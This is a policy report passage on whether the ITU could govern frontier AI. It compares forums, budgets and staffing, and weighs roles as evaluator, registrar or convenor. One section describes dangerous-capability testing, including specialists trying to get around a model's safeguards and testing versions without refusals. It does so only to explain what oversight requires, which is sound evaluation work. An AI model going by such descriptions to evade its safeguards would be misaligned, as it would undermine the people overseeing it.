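At the UN General Assembly, China has concentrated on development. China and 27 other countries, almost all of them developing, proposed *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 1 July 2024. According to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, the resolution was not binding and called for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. China could cite that phrase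 against American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

Universal forums suit China because they let it side with developing countries against the smaller forums that exclude it, and so far they have imposed no requirements on its developers. They could suit it less if a majority demanded registration or outside testing, and China's present enthusiasm is not good evidence of how it would vote on such a proposal.

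Russia works largely through the RCC, whose members discussed proposals on the "opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence" in July (RCC, 2026). The RCC was not among the six sponsors of changes to Resolution 214 that Rutkowski listed on 2 November. It may have put its proposals into another resolution, filed them late or dropped them. Russia's best-documented aim is a new conference on the telecommunication treaty. Its replies to complaints about jamming make it doubtful that Russia would accept limits on its own conduct.

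### What Doha decided

According to Gibson, ITU members reached consensus on priorities that included AI. CircleID describes these priorities as standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise for developing countries. Neither account mentions duties on developers or limits on models, and the ITU's closing announcement of 27 November did not report a new role in regulating AI.

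The Final Acts are still restricted, so the public does not know what happened to the American proposal. The announced priorities fit the American position nearly as well as the African and European ones, because the United States objected to work on governance, regulation and ethics, which standards for secure networks need not involve.

The United States probably did not get its full ban, because ITU members usually decide by consensus and too many of them value the ITU's advice on AI policy. But a milder sentence, such as one leaving AI governance to other UN bodies, could have attracted European support. If members failed to agree, the 2022 resolution would remain in force. The United States could accept that, since the resolution already keeps the ITU within its mandate.

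Members can still cooperate across political divisions on radio. On 26 November the conference adopted a resolution on spectrum for lunar exploration, jointly proposed by China, Russia and Brazil, according to *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Any country that operates on the Moon will need frequencies free of interference. No comparable common interest has yet brought the same governments together on frontier AI.

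### The competing homes

Governments that want international AI rules have several places to negotiate them. The table compares the main ones with the ITU.

| Forum | Members | Does it bind states on AI? | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All UN members in the Dialogue; 40 experts on the Panel | No | China supported both; the United States voted against the Panel |
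| AI summits | Governments the host invites | No | Both have taken part; the United States did not sign the Paris statement |
| OECD and G7 | 38 and 7 countries | No | The United States belongs to both, China to neither |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including Kenya and the EU | No | The United States was a founder; China was not |
| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that join | Yes, after ratification | The United States signed in 2024; China did not |
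| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries, under China's 2025 proposal | No binding rules proposed | China leads; the United States is unlikely to join |
| ITU | 194 states | Its treaties bind, but none covers frontier AI | Both are members |

The Council of Europe convention is the only forum in the table that creates binding duties on AI, but it exempts national defence. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so it doesn't guarantee that a frontier developer will face any particular rule. The network of institutes has much more expertise in testing models, but it can only share methods and results. China is absent from both, which is a serious gap.

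The UN Dialogue is the closest rival to the ITU because it lets developing countries take part without a dispute over what counts as telecommunications. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Aragba-Akpore reports that it will meet again in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly created it to discuss policy and build consensus, so it cannot adopt a treaty. But the Assembly can set up separate treaty negotiations on any subject, without relying on the ITU's definition of telecommunication.

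### All countries, or the few that host developers

The case for starting with a few governments is mainly practical. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China about 15 percent. If both agreed to register or halt large training runs, they would cover most of the world's frontier development, and the other 192 ITU members could not make up for either one's refusal. A small group could also exchange confidential information more safely and revise a threshold without waiting four years for a conference.

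Supporters of universal rules reply that a few governments would be deciding on risks that everyone bears. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals can do harm in Ghana, which had no part in approving it. The host countries also have a conflict of interest, because their companies earn the profits. They might agree on rules that protect those companies from new competitors but fail to address the most serious risks.

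Practical arguments also favour universality. Developers can build abroad, and American companies are already planning very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Anyone can run a model that its developer has published for download, so limits on deployment eventually need the cooperation of governments everywhere. A small group of countries would have to keep admitting members as frontier computing spread, and a country that had no say in the rules might demand major concessions before joining.

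The value of universal membership depends on the duty. An incident-reporting system improves with almost every member, because a dangerous failure can appear first in a country that has no developers. For evaluations, only the countries with the models and their developers are essential, although a wider group could ask for tests in more languages and share the results. A duty to halt training needs the United States and China first, and most other countries could join later with little loss of safety.

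A small group of states can write a treaty that many others join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the text of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, then opened it to everyone, and more than 100 states joined. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three governments could move quickly because they avoided a dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Negotiators could not avoid that dispute in a treaty on AI training runs, which take place indoors.

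For registering and halting training runs, agreement among the countries that host them is therefore more valuable than universal membership, and governments should seek it first. Countries with large data centres could join early, while others could send observers before the text is final and have a clear right to accede. The ITU could become useful when the treaty opened to all, if its members were willing to widen its mandate. The G77 would then have real bargaining power, and would probably ask for computing power, training and money in return for its support.

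## Could the ITU secretariat oversee frontier models?

If members widened the ITU's mandate to cover frontier AI, its secretariat in Geneva would have to oversee the models. The secretariat is short of money, and none of its published AI work involves testing a model for dangerous abilities. But it has long experience keeping technical records for governments that distrust one another.

### A frozen budget

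The ITU's regular budget for 2025 was 164.3 million Swiss francs (CHF), according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). The organisation ended the year with a surplus of CHF 11.4 million, mostly from one-off effects such as higher interest income. In ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), one Council member attributed the savings mainly to delayed recruitment and postponed work.

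Approved spending for 2026–2027 was CHF 6 million more than expected income, according to ITU's *Annual review of revenue and expenses of the implementation of the budget* (2026), so the secretariat has to save that amount. By spring 2026 it had found half of those savings by cutting travel and the use of outside contractors.

The ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (2026) proposes spending CHF 647 million over four years, including about 202 million on radio spectrum and 49 million on digital applications. Income would hardly grow while salaries and health care became more expensive, so the secretariat expects to reduce its staff moderately. The Doha conference had to approve the final plan, but the approved figures are not yet public. Gibson reports that the conference's decisions will determine the ITU's work programmes.

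Governments supply about 70 percent of the planned income. Each chooses how many contributory units to pay. Members have kept the unit at CHF 318,000 since 2006, although prices in Geneva have risen 10.5 percent. If the unit had kept up with inflation, the ITU would collect CHF 54.6 million more over the four years. The Council is discussing a method for revising the unit, but any increase would apply only from 2032.

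Five countries pay 37 percent of all government contributions. ITU's *Contributory units* (2026) lists 35 units for the United States, 30 for Japan, 25 for Germany, 21 for France and 20 for China. The number of units each country chooses only loosely reflects the size of its economy. Britain and India pay 10 units each, fewer than Australia or Saudi Arabia, and Indonesia pays one, the same as Guinea.

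The United States pays the ITU about CHF 11.1 million a year. Under the usual 15 percent limit on reductions, it could cut this by about CHF 1.7 million from one period to the next. The ITU would survive that, but the cut would exceed its special allocation for AI in 2026–2027.

That allocation was CHF 1 million from the 2025 savings, for 18 consultants and short-term project staff. That is about CHF 56,000 each over two years, so most are presumably part-time or on brief contracts. Their tasks include publicity, finding sponsors for AI for Good, maintaining a standards database and helping with competitions. The draft plan for 2028–2031 contains no stable funding for AI work, which depends mostly on voluntary contributions. Several Council members thought a dedicated AI fund was premature, while others worried that voluntary money was unreliable and unfair to developing countries.

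The staff are also unevenly placed to take on new technical work. The secretariat consists of a General Secretariat and a bureau for each of the three sectors. In recent voluntary departures, 38 people left the General Secretariat, two left the Development Bureau, and one each left the Radiocommunication and Standardization Bureaus. The technical bureaus lost few staff, but a hiring freeze across the whole secretariat then made it harder for them to fill vacancies. The ITU's 2025 review of its AI work identified more than 40 staff as "active AI curators", but they run programmes and do not evaluate frontier models.

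### What testing a frontier model requires

To find out whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the ITU would need biologists to design the tasks and judge the answers, engineers to give the model suitable tools and repeat the tests, and other specialists to try to get around the model's safeguards. If they did this badly, the model might fail a task that a determined attacker could get it to complete, and the ITU would report a dangerous model as safe.

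The team would also need access to the model before release, preferably to a version without the usual refusals. Testing only the public product would show how well its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if somebody removed them. To judge the developer's safety claims, evaluators may need internal test results and records of how staff use the model.

ITU staff could run the tests on the developer's computers, which would keep the model's weights where they are but might let the developer see the test questions. Alternatively, the ITU could hold a copy of the weights, which would make it an attractive target for intelligence services. Its present systems are poorly suited to protecting them. The UN's computing centre reviewed those systems for the ITU (ITU, 2026) and documented 135 operational challenges, 41 of them critical. It found no IT governance structure and rated the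 maturity of the overall architecture at 1.2 out of 5, against a target of 3 by the end of 2027. The rating reflects how well the ITU organises its technology and doesn't directly measure security, but no developer would want to entrust its weights to an organisation in this condition.

Incident reports would need a separate operation. Staff would have to receive them at any hour, confirm that they were genuine, judge their urgency and warn other governments without revealing how to repeat the attack. The ITU already has useful contacts from its work with governments on cybersecurity. According to the ITU, the number of countries with national teams for responding to cyber incidents rose from 109 in 2020 to 132 in 2024. Those teams could pass on reports of AI incidents, although many would need training to recognise them.

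Confidentiality may be the hardest requirement to meet for an organisation that answers to 194 governments. UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, and governments may not search their archives. These protections would help the ITU resist a government that demanded a rival's secrets, but also make it difficult for a developer to claim damages after a leak.

### The terms of access

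Outside evaluators currently depend on developers' consent for most of their access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

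These terms are generous by industry standards, and they show that an outsider can work inside a frontier developer without gaining control of the model. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and set the terms, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to inspect a bank even if the bank would prefer somebody else. METR also had a record of testing frontier models, which the ITU lacks. A developer that negotiated freely with the ITU would probably offer it less generous terms.

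A treaty could create a right of access, but that right would be of little use unless American and Chinese law penalized refusing an evaluator or hiding a model.

### Britain, the European Union and the ITU

Britain's AI Security Institute shows roughly what serious testing requires. In 2025 it reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and it can use national supercomputers. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research, policy and the rest of the AI Act. That year the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

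| | ITU secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | CHF 164.3 million in 2025 for all its work | About £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| People | More than 40 staff active in AI programmes | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff |
| Access to models | No right of access | By agreement with developers | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
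| Penalties for developers | None | None | Fines and restrictions on sale in the EU |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use these powers against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. The British institute has no such powers and relies on developers to cooperate, which they do partly because its staff find problems the developers want to fix.

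The ITU has neither the institute's expertise nor the Commission's powers. Matching the British budget would cost it roughly CHF 70 million a year, more than 40 percent of its planned spending for 2025. If governments shared the cost in proportion to their contributions, the contributory unit would rise by almost CHF 200,000, or 62 percent. The United States would pay an extra CHF 7 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. But members have refused even to adjust the unit for inflation.

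### What the Radiocommunication Bureau does well

The Radiocommunication Bureau has the most relevant experience in the secretariat, because its engineers already apply the same rules to filings from rival governments. An AI register would need staff who processed American and Chinese training runs the same way.

The Bureau also combines measurements from different countries when national monitoring stations look for a source of interference. It could likewise compare reports from several national AI testing institutes and point out contradictions, even if it could not repeat the tests.

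The Bureau's record on speed is mixed. In 2026 it took about 14 months, instead of four, to publish the details of certain satellite filings. Officials told the Council that the delay affected only one type of submission and that they handled the other notifications on time. The Bureau's director said it was staffed for a time when a filing usually covered one satellite, whereas one filing may now cover tens of thousands. The Bureau needed three more engineers to clear the backlog, and the savings would pay for two and a half. New engineers can need up to a year of training to become fully effective.

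An AI register would have far fewer entries, so volume would be less of a problem, but dependence on a few experts would still matter. The Bureau's satellite software relies in places on the knowledge of a single person, and modernising it would cost more than CHF 3 million. If only one or two people understood how to count training computation, an AI register could stop working properly when they left.

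The Bureau's competence took decades to build. Governments agreed in 1906 to notify an international office of certain radio stations, and in 1947 they created a board of full-time experts to examine frequency assignments. The present Bureau took over much of that work in the 1990s. Over the same period, governments trained their own radio engineers, built monitoring stations and negotiated the tables against which the Bureau checks each filing. Without these national efforts, the Bureau would have little to examine and nobody to correct a transmitter that broke the rules.

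Very few governments have an equivalent body for frontier AI. The ITU could help create more by running study groups, which it does well. It has already worked with the World Health Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization on methods for assessing medical AI, which national medicine regulators can adapt. Test methods for frontier models could spread similarly, but governments would still have to hire people able to use them.

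### Evaluator, registrar or convenor

The ITU could test frontier models itself, keep a register that relied on national institutes, or only bring people together. The costs below are rough. The estimate for testing assumes a budget like the British institute's. The estimate for the register covers 20 staff at CHF 250,000 each, including overheads, plus CHF 3 million for secure systems and audits. The estimate for bringing people together covers eight staff.

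| Role | Extra cost a year | Who tests the models | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | About CHF 70 million | The ITU | It would judge companies that fund it and the governments behind them |
| Registrar | About CHF 8 million | Certified national institutes | It would judge institutes run by its largest contributors |
| Convenor | About CHF 2 million | Nobody on the ITU's behalf | Sponsors could influence what it discusses |

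If the ITU evaluated frontier models, countries without their own testing institute would have results that did not come from a developer or its government. These would be valuable to a government in Africa or Latin America deciding whether to allow a foreign model. But the ITU would have to compete for testers with developers that can pay them far more. It could borrow staff, since the ITU says its plan for raising resources encourages governments and other partners to lend experts and equipment. A tester lent by a developer would have a conflict of interest, and so might one lent by a government that wanted its national company to pass.

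Industry money would make it harder for the ITU to publish an unfavourable finding. Sector Members gave CHF 4.3 million in voluntary contributions and sponsorship in 2025, according to ITU (2026), and non-members gave another CHF 1.9 million. The ITU also expects about CHF 56 million in regular dues from Sector Members over 2028–2031, or about 9 percent of its income. No single company could bankrupt the ITU by leaving, but the ITU would still have to fund its evaluators entirely from government contributions and manage them separately. The evaluators should not accept sponsorship or secondments from developers.

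The registrar model fits the ITU's abilities much better. A developer would file its training run with a national institute, which would test the model and send the ITU a signed summary. ITU staff would check that the file was complete, record it and tell other governments which institute had done the testing. The ITU would never receive the weights or the most sensitive results. At CHF 8 million a year, this would add about CHF 22,500 to the contributory unit, less than the CHF 33,400 that inflation alone would have added since 2006.

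The ITU would depend on the honesty and skill of the institutes, so somebody would have to certify them. A team of experts from several countries could watch an institute repeat a standard test and check how it protected itself from political pressure. The International Civil Aviation Organization offers a precedent, as it audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to supervise the airlines. But ITU staff would find it awkward to fail the American or Chinese institute, and a government that disliked the verdict could stop sending files. Independent reviewers with fixed terms would reduce this conflict of interest, but they could not make a government cooperate.

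Developers could pay for the register through filing fees. If they filed 100 training runs a year, a fee of CHF 80,000 per run would cover the estimated cost, and would be a very small fraction of the cost of a frontier run. The ITU has had trouble with its satellite fees, though. It collected CHF 16.2 million in 2024–2025, little more than half of what it budgeted for the following two years, and members still disagree about which overheads the fees should cover. Under accounting rules, the ITU can count a satellite fee as income only after it publishes the filing, so a backlog also delays revenue. Governments would do better to guarantee the AI register's basic budget and use fees to reimburse themselves.

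Many countries would have no certified institute at first. They could use another country's or share one with others, as smaller countries sometimes do with specialised laboratories. They would depend somewhat on the governments that had institutes, but this would cost much less than building dozens of weak ones.

The ITU could start almost immediately if it only convened meetings. It already helps run the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel, and it could add closed technical meetings where testers compared methods and discussed incidents. It would need no access to models and little new equipment. The meetings could help national institutes improve, but developers and governments could ignore their conclusions, and nobody would have to report an incident or submit a model for testing. Sponsors should still have no say over the agenda or the choice of speakers, because the institutes would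 need to discuss failures in the sponsors' products.
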